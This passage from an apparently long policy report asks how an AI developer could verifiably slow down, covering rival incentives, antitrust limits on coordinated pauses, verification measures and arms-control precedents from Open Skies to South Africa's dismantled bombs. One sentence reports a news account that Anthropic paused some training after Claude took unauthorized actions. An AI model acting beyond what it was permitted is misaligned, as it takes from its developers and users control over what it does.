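Let p be the rival's belief that the developer has slowed down. In the assurance game, the rival's expected payoff is 4p + (1 − p) from slowing down and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so slowing down is better once p exceeds 50%. In the earlier Bayes example, weak evidence left p at 39% and strong evidence raised it to 79%, so only the strong evidence would change the rival's decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better by one point at every value of p, so no evidence that the developer has slowed down would change the rival's decision.

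A developer usually has several rivals and can't show its evidence only to those inclined to respond with restraint. A nervous competitor might use a six-week delay to finish its safety tests, but an aggressive one might launch a product, sign customers to one-year contracts and recruit researchers frustrated by the wait. The leading American developers are only a few months apart, by Amodei's account, so six weeks could change their order.

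Anthropic avoided some of this risk in an earlier, smaller slowdown by describing it afterwards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, after incidents it disclosed in July. Most of that training had resumed by the time the company disclosed the pause. It had also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, while product teams stopped developing new features. This information would have been more useful to a competitor at the start, but the delay also meant that rivals who might have slowed down in response found out too late.

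The same episode suggests a compromise. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old work. A developer could likewise announce a slowdown when it begins and publish the conditions for ending it, without giving a date. Competitors would then have no guaranteed window to exploit, and an auditor could still confirm the restart. The November announcement instead promised a delay of at least six weeks, which competitors could plan around.

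### When does slowing down become an antitrust problem?

American antitrust law mostly leaves a developer free to slow down by itself. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and a company that decides alone has made no agreement. Felstead (2026) concludes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a one-sided pause therefore raises little concern. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about a pause made under public pressure, as long as there is no express or implied agreement with a competitor.

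An agreed pause is much riskier. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output are a classic example, and a joint promise to stop developing products looks like one. Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not accept safety as a defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition would endanger the public.

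Verification increases the antitrust risk of a joint pause because, as Felstead points out, the commitments, notices and checks that make the pause work also help prove that an agreement exists. Companies that lose an antitrust case can owe three times the damage they caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

A developer that starts alone could still come to face this legal risk. Suppose it publishes a 20% cap on capabilities research, and two competitors announce the same cap within a month. Parallel behavior alone doesn't prove an agreement, but a plaintiff would ask what their executives had discussed beforehand. The White House accord commits its signatories to regular meetings on safety standards, and the plaintiff could ask about those. A developer should keep its own record of why it chose the cap, dated before any such meeting.

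Exchanging figures can be illegal even without an agreement to slow down, if it weakens competition. Capacity and launch dates are especially sensitive. American regulators used to say they would normally leave an exchange alone if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed, and none made up more than a quarter of any figure. They withdrew that guidance in 2023, but lawyers still use it as a rough test. Frontier developers are so few that they would struggle to meet these conditions, and the data in a fortnightly compute report would be far too recent. Publishing figures for everyone is safer than sending them privately to competitors, since customers and regulators can use them too. An auditor who works for several developers must also avoid passing one developer's plans to another.

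The wording of a public announcement can also create antitrust risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used an earnings call to describe the terms on which the company would end a price war. "We will slow down if our competitors do" is closer to an offer than "We will train nothing larger until January," which states a decision. Anthropic's June statement was conditional on competitors in this way, but it is a poor match for the Valassis case because it was about safety and called for a public process. In Europe, 14 container shipping lines agreed in 2016 to change how they announced price increases, after the European Commission worried that the announcements helped them coordinate. A developer can lower the risk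 by giving its own reasons for slowing down and not mentioning competitors, although influencing them may be the point of the announcement.

### What governments have said about coordination

The Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry on February 23, 2026 into possible new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) adds that both agencies were still pursuing companies that share competitively sensitive information. Several submissions to the inquiry asked for protection for AI safety work, according to Felstead. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) had argued in March that policymakers already had the tools to reduce the labs' fear of liability.

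In April Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said his team talked every day about collaboration and information-sharing among AI companies. Asked about a reported partnership between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to stop Chinese companies copying their models, he said only that the division monitored such things. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) also quotes him as open to "creative solutions". A cautious company lawyer could not rely on that, and neither federal antitrust agency appears to have said since whether coordinated pacing would be lawful.

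A law requiring developers to slow down would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The staff petition in July was a step in that direction, asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic has since called for a "lawful, verifiable" way to coordinate pacing. But Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause, and the White House accord is not legally binding, so it doesn't protect companies that agree to slow down.

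Other laws affect who can see the evidence. Anthropic's shares rose sharply on the day it announced its delay, so an evaluator who knew about the delay in advance and bought shares could have faced an insider trading case. American export rules can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. A developer might therefore need a US government license before letting Chinese inspectors read its code, which would make a voluntary measure depend on government approval.

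### The four measures compared

Narrow claims reduce the security, competitive and legal drawbacks of every measure, because the checker needs to see less and the public learns less. They work best when the developer has promised something equally narrow, such as starting no training run above a certain size before January.

| Measure | What it reveals | To whom | Main cost | What reduces the cost |
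| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing compute totals | The size of a training run and, with test scores, how efficient the developer's methods are | Everyone | Competitors learn that a cheaper method exists | Publishing at release, rounding, or giving one upper limit for several models |
| Having outsiders confirm how clusters are used | Job logs, research plans and staff names to the checker; compute shares or a verdict to the public | An auditor or evaluators, then everyone | Thieves can attack the auditor, and competitors can predict prices and launches | Keeping logs on site, filing hashes, publishing bands instead of exact shares, and using an auditor who keeps clients' plans separate |
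| Reporting training runs to governments | Planned dates and sizes | Officials, and anyone who hacks or persuades them | Leaks of launch plans, with little control over how officials use them | Reporting only runs above a set size, and publishing the notice later |
| Opening data centers to inspection | Chip counts, layouts, power equipment and security routines | Inspectors and whoever sends them | Help for spies and saboteurs, and exposure of the cloud company's other customers | Neutral inspectors, escorts, a ban on phones, and visits limited to counting chips or checking that power is off |

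## Which one-sided offers of openness in arms control were believed?

Between 1985 and 1993, the Soviet Union and South Africa each let outsiders examine military secrets without first getting a matching concession. Outside experts mostly believed what they could measure. Governments were harder to persuade to act, sometimes even when they accepted the evidence. The Reagan administration, for example, came to treat the Soviet halt in nuclear testing as a fact but still refused to join it.

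Much of what we know about the Soviet cases comes from participants, chiefly the American physicists Frank von Hippel and Thomas Cochran, who may be inclined to believe their work mattered. We can partly check their accounts against Soviet Communist Party papers and American government statements from the time.

### The test moratorium and the seismic stations

On July 30, 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev, the new leader of the Soviet Union, announced that his country would stop testing nuclear weapons for the rest of the year, and for longer if the United States did the same. The United States kept testing, but Gorbachev extended the moratorium, and it lasted until February 1987.

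American officials argued that the Soviets had stopped testing only after deploying a new generation of warheads, while the United States still had to test warheads for its new missiles (von Hippel 2013). They also said nobody could verify a moratorium. According to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), they suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small tests at their main site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

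Distant instruments could already partly test that suggestion. In 1979 a seismic array in Norway had detected a half-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk, 4,000 kilometers away, during an earthquake in the Pacific. The explosion, about a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb, stood out because its waves had higher frequencies than most of the earthquake's. High-frequency waves fade with distance, so instruments closer to the site could detect much smaller explosions.

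In October 1985 Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who advised Gorbachev, suggested to von Hippel that a private group might monitor the test site, since the US government wasn't interested. The following May, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group where Cochran worked, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. Its seismologists set up the first station on July 9, 1986, and by the end of August American and Soviet teams were running three, each about 200 kilometers from the test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the permanent instruments, planned for deep boreholes, could detect explosions of a few tons at the site.

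Hoffman (2010) reports in *The Glasnost tours* that the Soviet military strongly opposed the seismic monitoring project. Many members of the Politburo, the country's top leadership, also disliked opening up without getting anything in return. Velikhov later told von Hippel that when Gorbachev wondered whether to let the work go ahead, Velikhov replied that the Americans were already there. The Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), dated the day the first station opened, approved the project and ordered the propaganda department to publicize it in *Pravda* and on television. The Soviet leaders clearly wanted the publicity, but a seismometer would have recorded a nuclear test whatever their motives.

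The stations arrived 11 months into the moratorium, so they provided no evidence about the period before that. They also monitored only one site. Norwegian arrays covered the other Soviet test site, on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, but a government could in principle test somewhere else. Cochran cited an estimate that verifying a ban on tests above about one kiloton would take 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union.

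The Soviet military also insisted that the Americans switch off their instruments if testing resumed. After testing resumed on February 26, 1987, an officer flew to each station a few days before every test to seal the equipment. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, reported that the stations were not operating about half the time over the next two months. But the NRDC received formal advance notice of Soviet tests, which the Soviet Union had not previously announced.

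### Congress was persuaded and the administration was not

On August 8, 1986, the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. This was the first binding moratorium the House had passed. Paine, then a congressional staffer who had helped draft the measure, recalls in *Christopher Paine Oral History* that even campaigners for a test ban had given it no chance. The NRDC believed its project had helped persuade moderates such as Representative Les Aspin that Soviet attitudes toward verification might be changing. The project's seismologists had been recording for only 30 days, with temporary instruments, so the House was probably responding more to the access itself than to their measurements.

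The measure didn't become law that year. Negotiators for the House and Senate dropped it just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland in October.

The administration had a reason for testing that seismic monitoring could not address. The White House (1986) said in March that the United States needed a moderate level of testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack. In August, with the first monitoring stations running, the State Department repeated that a moratorium was not in the country's security interests (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*, 1986). If the administration meant this, it preferred to test even if the Soviets stopped, which made its situation a prisoner's dilemma rather than an assurance game, and perfect proof of Soviet restraint wouldn't have changed its decision.

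The US government does seem to have believed that the Soviets had stopped testing. In *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives*, a report that accused Moscow of breaking several treaties, Reagan (1987) treated the moratorium as real. He complained that the Soviets must have kept their test sites ready, because they resumed testing so quickly.

Officials also made the project harder to carry out. The NRDC had promised the Soviets matching stations around the American test site in Nevada. The administration wouldn't let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites unless they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a method of measuring large explosions with a cable buried close to the bomb. It wanted Moscow to accept CORRTEX for checking compliance with an unratified 1974 treaty that limited tests to 150 kilotons. In California, the Soviet seismologists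 had to choose the sites from slides, maps and rock samples.

The Kazakh stations could also help settle a dispute over that treaty. The administration thought the Soviets had probably exceeded the limit. But waves from an explosion in Kazakhstan lose less strength underground than waves from one in Nevada, so a Soviet test looks bigger from far away than an American test of the same size. The US government knew the yields of its own tests, so the scientists could measure how much strength the waves had lost by recording those tests in Kazakhstan. Cochran said the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance. At the end of 1987 the administration still stood by its finding of a likely violation while it waited for further studies.

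Even so, the two governments agreed in September 1987 to run joint experiments at each other's test sites. *The politics of verification* concludes that the talks, which ended in 1990, produced new checking procedures and changed attitudes about Soviet compliance. It also argues that people who wanted to keep testing had exaggerated the technical uncertainties.

Congress forced a halt to US nuclear testing in 1992, through a spending bill that President George H. W. Bush decided not to veto just before an election. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since that September. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) traces the law to the House vote of 1986. The link is plausible, since Congress was returning to the same idea, but by 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia hadn't tested for two years. The seismic stations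 deserve some of the credit, but probably not most of it.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each superpower to build new radars for early warning of a missile attack only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help guide defensive missiles. In 1983 American intelligence spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 465 miles from the nearest border. The Soviets said it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty permitted.

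Soviet officials knew their claim about the radar was untrue. In Katayev (1986), an internal note, a Communist Party official admitted that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. Nine months later, on September 5, 1987, Velikhov brought three members of Congress to see it, along with several staff members and scientists. The visitors spent four hours at the site, took about 1,000 photographs, and brought home samples of the concrete.

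The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reported that the visitors had concluded the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time". The buildings were shoddy and at least two years from completion. They also had no protection against a nuclear blast, which a radar would need to direct defensive missiles in a war. The spacing of the antenna's parts meant that its wavelength was too long to direct missiles.

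One of the congressmen, Jim Moody, gave a more careful account in The Christian Science Monitor's *A visit to Krasnoyarsk*. He thought the radar was poorly suited to tracking satellites too, and that its location fitted early warning best. If so, it would be a "technical violation" once it was working. The CIA had come to a close conclusion in a secret report the year before. According to Hoffman, the report found that the radar was meant to close a gap in the Soviet warning system and that the Soviets had chosen the site to save money and be near transport.

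The State Department called the visit "a small but welcome step" and said it changed nothing. Reagan took the same view in December, and both were right on the legal question. The radar's location and orientation violated the treaty, and satellites had already shown both. The visitors had good evidence that the radar would be of little use in fighting a war, but this didn't make it legal. They were also unlikely to change Congress's mind, since the House had voted 416–0 in May that the radar broke the treaty.

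In October 1987 Gorbachev told George Shultz, the American secretary of state, that the Soviets would stop building the radar for a year. Shultz demanded that they dismantle it. Reagan also objected in his report that the remaining work was all indoors, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had stopped. The visitors had photographed the interior in September, but nobody had arranged for them to come back and compare.

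A memo of November 21, 1987, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, shows that senior Soviet officials still hoped to trade the radar for concessions. They suggested freezing work on it if the United States did the same with a radar in Britain. As a last resort, they would dismantle the Soviet radar's equipment if both sides promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. The Americans refused to make concessions in return for the correction of a violation.

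Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, told parliament in October 1989 that the radar was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort out the matter. Hoffman doubts this explanation because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memo. The Soviets then tore the radar down.

Hoffman treats the admission as a result of Velikhov's campaign for openness. American pressure must have mattered at least as much, because Washington had made dismantlement a condition for a treaty on long-range weapons. Still, the visit made the cover story harder to keep up, because the Americans now had a thousand photographs and even friendly visitors thought the supposed satellite tracker was badly designed for tracking satellites.

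### A warhead on the Black Sea

By 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating START, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. The Soviets wanted it to cover nuclear cruise missiles on ships. American negotiators replied that inspectors could not tell these apart from conventional cruise missiles without intrusive checks. Velikhov and Cochran set out to show that inspectors could tell them apart without such checks.

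On July 5, 1989, an American team boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava* near Yalta, which had a single nuclear-armed missile in a launcher on deck. The Soviets were so worried about revealing the warhead's design that they had rehearsed for weeks. The Americans put a germanium detector, which separates gamma rays by energy, on the launcher about 70 centimeters from the center of the warhead and ran it for 20 minutes. Because each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, could identify uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons. They concluded that they could probably have detected both from four meters away, where the radiation would be roughly 33 times weaker, and that such a measurement doesn't reveal detailed information about the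 design.

Soviet physicists strapped a neutron detector to a helicopter and picked up the warhead from as far as 70 meters away. One of them told von Hippel that they had also flown the detector past American warships. Von Hippel doubted that the US Navy would let a Soviet helicopter get so close until he saw photographs of American sailors waving at it.

The *Slava* experiment showed that inspectors could find an exposed warhead without learning how it worked. But the ship's missile was unshielded and in plain view, so the experiment did not answer the Navy's main objection, which was that a cheat could shield warheads, put them below deck or leave them on shore. A detection proves that a warhead is present, but a limit on warheads depends on trusting inspections that find none, and those prove much less.

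American negotiators kept verified limits on these missiles out of START, but in June 1990 the United States accepted a political commitment that neither side would deploy more than 880. The experiment may have made such limits seem more practical, but the largest change came in 1991, as the Soviet Union fell apart. Bush and Gorbachev ordered all nuclear cruise missiles off their ships on their own authority, without waiting for inspectors to count the warheads.

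Three days after the experiment, Velikhov took the Americans to Sary Shagan, a test range in Kazakhstan where the Pentagon said the Soviets had lasers that could attack satellites. He had proposed such a visit in 1987, but party officials refused, saying visitors would quickly see how old the equipment was. The Americans found a set of lasers with a total output of about 100 watts, and another of 20 kilowatts, while the United States was testing one of about a megawatt. When von Hippel's group showed pictures to American weapons scientists, one exclaimed, "Toys!" By refusing the visit in 1987, Soviet officials had left an exaggerated American estimate of Soviet strength uncorrected for two years.

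### South Africa opens its books

On March 24, 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament that the country had secretly built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, and had already taken them apart. No other country had built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them.

IAEA inspectors had been working in South Africa since November 1991. The country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that July and declared its nuclear material, but it hadn't told the inspectors about its bombs. It had melted the weapons' uranium into ingots and presented them as part of its opening inventory, according to recollections from the IAEA's side published by PNNL, an American government laboratory. The inspectors could weigh and analyze the ingots, but they couldn't determine from this whether South Africa had hidden others.

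The African National Congress, the main opposition movement, was publicly making that accusation. South African History Online says the government had at first hoped never to admit the program existed, but under outside scrutiny it could no longer stay silent.

To find out whether anything was missing, the inspectors had to work out how much highly enriched uranium South Africa could ever have made. Natural uranium is about 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. An enrichment plant splits it into a product with more uranium-235 and waste with less. The plant doesn't create or destroy any, so

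feed × its uranium-235 share = (product × its share) + (waste × its share).

Inspectors can calculate how much enriched uranium a plant made from records of how much uranium went in and how depleted the waste was. For example, a hypothetical plant that processes 100 tonnes of natural uranium into a product containing 90% uranium-235 and waste containing 0.45% must have made about 291 kilograms of product. If the waste really contained 0.43%, the plant made about 314 kilograms. The difference of roughly 22 kilograms is most of what a bomb needs by the IAEA's rule of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so small errors in old measurements matter a great deal.

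South Africa had destroyed about 12,000 documents on the weapons program, but the operating records of the plant that made the bomb material survived. The IAEA team used those records and other technical data to assess how much the plant could have produced, and found it "reasonable to conclude" that this was consistent with the amount South Africa declared. The team had given lower priority to a second, larger plant, built to make reactor fuel, and was only starting to investigate an apparent discrepancy in that plant's uranium-235 figures.

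After de Klerk's speech, the IAEA added weapons specialists to the team and asked it to check that the bomb program had really ended. In *在南非的核查*, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), who had been senior officials in the IAEA's inspection department, stress that the work relied heavily on South African cooperation, because the inspectors needed to enter closed plants and read historical records. South Africa could have made the work easier by letting inspectors watch the dismantling, which they instead had to reconstruct from the records that were left.

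The ANC welcomed the disclosure but remained suspicious. In 1994 it won South Africa's first democratic election and took control of the state, including its nuclear sites and archives. The new leaders had good reason to expose any secret stockpile their predecessors had left, and none has come to light. That is strong evidence for de Klerk's account, but he could not have offered it in 1993.

### Why some people believed and others did not

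People more readily believed measurements made by experts they regarded as their own. Many in Congress accepted measurements by American seismologists using American instruments. The Reagan administration didn't see the NRDC as acting for it, and said after the Krasnoyarsk visit that such tours were no substitute for effective verification. It took measurements at Soviet test sites more seriously once government scientists were going to make them. The IAEA had more standing in South Africa because its member governments had asked it to check whether the declaration was complete. But the ANC, which had no inspectors of its own, remained doubtful.

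The evidence worked best on questions that instruments or records could settle. Seismometers can show whether a large explosion has occurred near Semipalatinsk, and a gamma-ray detector can show whether a nearby launcher holds a warhead. At Krasnoyarsk, the visitors tried to judge what an unfinished building was for and reached a conclusion that the Soviets later contradicted. Even in South Africa, inspectors could answer the question about one plant much sooner than the one about the whole country. After Iraq, the IAEA knew that a correct declaration might still be incomplete.

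Repeated access helped too. The seismologists stayed for months in rotating teams, and the IAEA's inspectors had worked in South Africa for more than a year when de Klerk's speech gave them new questions to ask. The visitors to Krasnoyarsk had one afternoon, so their evidence was already out of date when Gorbachev promised to stop construction. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. An early, limited visit can therefore be useful even if it convinces few people, as long as it leads to another.

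The offers also needed an audience that could put pressure on a government. FBIS (1986), a US government analysis of foreign broadcasts, judged that Gorbachev's August 1986 speech extending the moratorium was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. It added that he had gone to unusual lengths to justify the extension to the Soviet public and might be under pressure to resume testing. He was asking his military to wait while American voters and legislators argued. Congress could eventually stop American tests because it controlled the funding, but this took six years from the first House vote, and Gorbachev's moratorium had lasted only 19 months.

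## Which offers of openness were dismissed or disbelieved, and why?

None of the five offers of openness described here, made between 1955 and 2019, settled the doubts of the governments they were aimed at. Sometimes the rival missed a real chance, but more often it had good reason to doubt, and evidence from defectors or battlefield debris later proved it at least partly right.

### Open Skies, 1955

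At a summit in Geneva on July 21, 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other's aircraft photograph whatever they chose. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, the idea came from a panel of advisers that met in June, and American officials kept it secret from most of their own delegation. Eisenhower presented it as protection against surprise attack and a first step toward inspected disarmament.

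Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, rejected the plan at the buffet that evening. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, called the reaction "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would only help each side's intelligence service confirm the fragments of information it already had, and would leave armaments unchanged. Eisenhower reminded Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defense minister, that he would have paid many rubles for such photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime, which tended to support Khrushchev's objection.

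Accounts differ on whether Khrushchev thought the offer was sincere. Bohlen, who was there, wrote that Khrushchev was convinced of Eisenhower's sincerity. But a week after the offer, Eisenhower told his National Security Council that Khrushchev had called it impractical and mainly propaganda, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). American leaders do seem to have meant it, since at the same secret meeting Secretary of State John Foster Dulles described the offer as dramatic but also serious and urged the council not to treat it as a propaganda stunt.

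But the Soviets would have gained less from the exchange, because they could already learn a great deal about American bases from maps and newspapers, while the Americans had few ways to see inside the Soviet Union. Eisenhower had approved the U-2 spy plane eight months earlier, and it began flying over Soviet territory in 1956. Khrushchev was therefore right that the United States badly wanted the photographs for intelligence.

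Khrushchev also had a weakness to hide. State Department historians note that he claimed to have developed numerous intercontinental missiles. American photographs eventually showed that the Soviet bomber and missile forces were much smaller than many in Washington had feared. Khrushchev's son Sergei later said his father had worried that the Americans might attack sooner if they learned how weak the Soviet Union was. If so, accepting the openness that Eisenhower offered as reassurance would have exposed a bluff that Khrushchev relied on for safety.

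Some Americans were nervous too. Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet planes simultaneously dropping nuclear bombs during supposedly peaceful flights. Dulles replied that the plan might need relatively few aircraft.

### The 1969 renunciation of biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defense. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years, but Nixon didn't invite the Soviets to check. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned these weapons. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* says the two governments had removed on-site verification and a ban on research from an earlier British draft.

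The Soviet leadership had already approved a massive expansion of its own bioweapons program at the end of 1971. The program came to include five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

Soviet leaders may have thought Nixon was lying and tried to keep up with a suspected secret American program, or they may have believed him and seen a chance to get ahead. Either belief would explain the buildup, so the buildup isn't evidence for one over the other.

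Some evidence of disbelief comes from the standard history of the Soviet biological weapons program, by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. As summarized in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, it describes an existing Soviet belief that the United States had never ended its own offensive program. American intelligence may have strengthened this belief by running a deception operation in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a clandestine biological program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake".

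One channel for American disinformation was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans and passed false reports to Moscow. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". The false reports gave Soviet officials a secret reason to doubt a public American promise that was true.

Whether the deception caused the expansion is much less clear. The Soviet program dated back to 1928, according to CISSM (2013), and senior scientists and a department of the General Staff had their own reasons to want it to grow. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say only that the deception may have reinforced a belief that people in Moscow already held. They also learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than from declassified records, and people who worked on an illegal program have a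 motive to say they thought the Americans had one too.

The best witness is probably Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organization that hid much of the Soviet biological weapons program. In his memoir, Alibek says he believed in a secret American program until December 1991, when he toured four American sites with a Soviet delegation and saw that the weapons work had stopped long before. He moved to the United States the next year. His story suggests that visits could change some minds, but this one came 22 years after Nixon's announcement and didn't change the official Soviet position. The delegation claimed that the Americans had kept a mothballed capability.

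### Chemical weapons at Shikhany, 1987

In 1987 the Soviet Union admitted for the first time that it had chemical weapons. That October it invited foreign diplomats and military experts to Shikhany, a chemical warfare center on the Volga, to encourage agreement on a treaty banning them. More than 130 people from 45 countries came, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Information on the presentation at the Shikhany military facility* (1987). The hosts showed them 19 munitions, ranging from missile warheads to a hand grenade, and gave the weight and chemical filling of each type. The hosts also destroyed a 250-kilogram bomb filled with the nerve agent sarin in front of the visitors.

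Western diplomats called the visit to see Soviet chemical weapons a "first step", but some military delegates doubted that they had seen every type of weapon (NZPA-AFP, *Display of Soviet chemical weapons*). A British minister told Parliament that the weapons on show generally dated from the 1950s, though they might still be in service (Hansard, 1987).

The larger dispute was about the size of the Soviet chemical weapons stockpile. In December the Soviet government announced that it had about 50,000 tons, roughly the same as the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Disclose Size of Chemical Arms Stockpile*. Britain had estimated the year before that the Soviets had 300,000 tonnes of nerve agent alone (Hansard (1986)). British officials pressed for an explanation, including during visits between Shikhany and Britain's chemical defense laboratory, but a minister said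 a year later that they had received none (Hansard (1988)).

Differences in counting could explain part of such a gap. The Soviet figure covered only the toxic agent. One of the artillery shells at Shikhany weighed 22.2 kilograms and held 1.3 kilograms of sarin, so anyone who counted whole shells would get a total 17 times as high. Press reports put the Soviet "arsenal" at 510,000 to 612,000 tonnes, which might have included casings. But casings can't explain the British estimate, which was explicitly for nerve agent.

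Western governments also had little evidence for estimating the size of the Soviet stockpile. The CIA's *Soviet Chemical Warfare Agent Production Program* judged that the Soviets could have made large amounts of agent "relatively undetected". Inspecting 19 sample weapons did not reduce that uncertainty, because a country with 50,000 tons could have displayed the same weapons as one with 500,000.

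Later evidence supported the Soviet figure more than the British one. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and international inspectors confirmed in 2017 that it had destroyed all of this stock. However, the Center of Ecological Policy of Russia (1994) argued that Soviet factories had made many times that amount and that much of it was buried at unrecorded sites. Western analysts may therefore have been more accurate about past production than about the usable stock.

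The military delegates were right that their hosts had left something out. In the early 1990s Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the Soviet program, revealed that it had been developing a new family of nerve agents, now known as Novichok, since the 1970s. The Soviets had promised to show their "standard" munitions, which did not include secret experimental agents, so the display could be accurate and still conceal the most important current work.

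### Biological site visits, 1991 to 1994

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the illegal program. The British and American leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited their experts to visit. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who went on every visit, describes these events in VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002*.

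The first visits, to four Soviet institutes in January 1991, went badly. The two sides had spent so long negotiating details such as team size and vaccinations that the institutes had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one site, officials closed the plague laboratories to the visitors, citing quarantine rules. At another, technicians admitted to smallpox research, but their superiors then contradicted them. The staff of Pasechnik's old institute said its milling machines were for grinding salt. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal documents in which the Soviet leadership debated the cover-up.

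After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia admitted the violation. In a September 1992 joint statement with the United States and Britain, it said that it had stopped offensive research and would accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time. A Russian commission then investigated Pasechnik's institute and reported nothing wrong. According to Kelly, the American and British observers had to ask the questions while the Russian investigators watched.

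In 1993 and 1994 the visitors returned to one of the four institutes and saw three new sites. At the new sites, the Russians used legal boundaries to keep them out of neighboring buildings, and offered access only if they gave up other sites. The visitors still found large production lines in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols, and space for equipment to fill weapons. This was good evidence about the Soviet weapons program, but it couldn't show whether Russia had ended it, because the military laboratories stayed closed.

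Russia insisted on visits in return. Its inspectors went to two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, one of which had been a government anthrax plant during the Second World War. The equipment there plainly dated from the 1940s. Pfizer was worried about its trade secrets and let the Russians in only after Vice President Al Gore personally intervened. Kelly thinks the drug industry's anger contributed to the American rejection of a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. The visits also did nothing to resolve the doubts about Russia.

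Both sides had complaints. The Americans and British had described their old weapons programs in confidence and thought the account Russia eventually gave was far from complete. Russia had made its own allegations about Western sites. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state about the visits and got no reply.

Kelly nevertheless considers the process a significant achievement because it confirmed what Pasechnik had said and led to some equipment being dismantled. He also calls it a lost opportunity for Russia, which might have been complying by then and had no other way to prove it.

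### The 9M729 missile, 2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. From 2013 the United States complained to Russia about a new cruise missile, the 9M729. According to *The Future of Arms Control Post-Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (Thompson, 2019), Russia denied for several years that the missile existed, then acknowledged it in late 2017 but said its range was legal.

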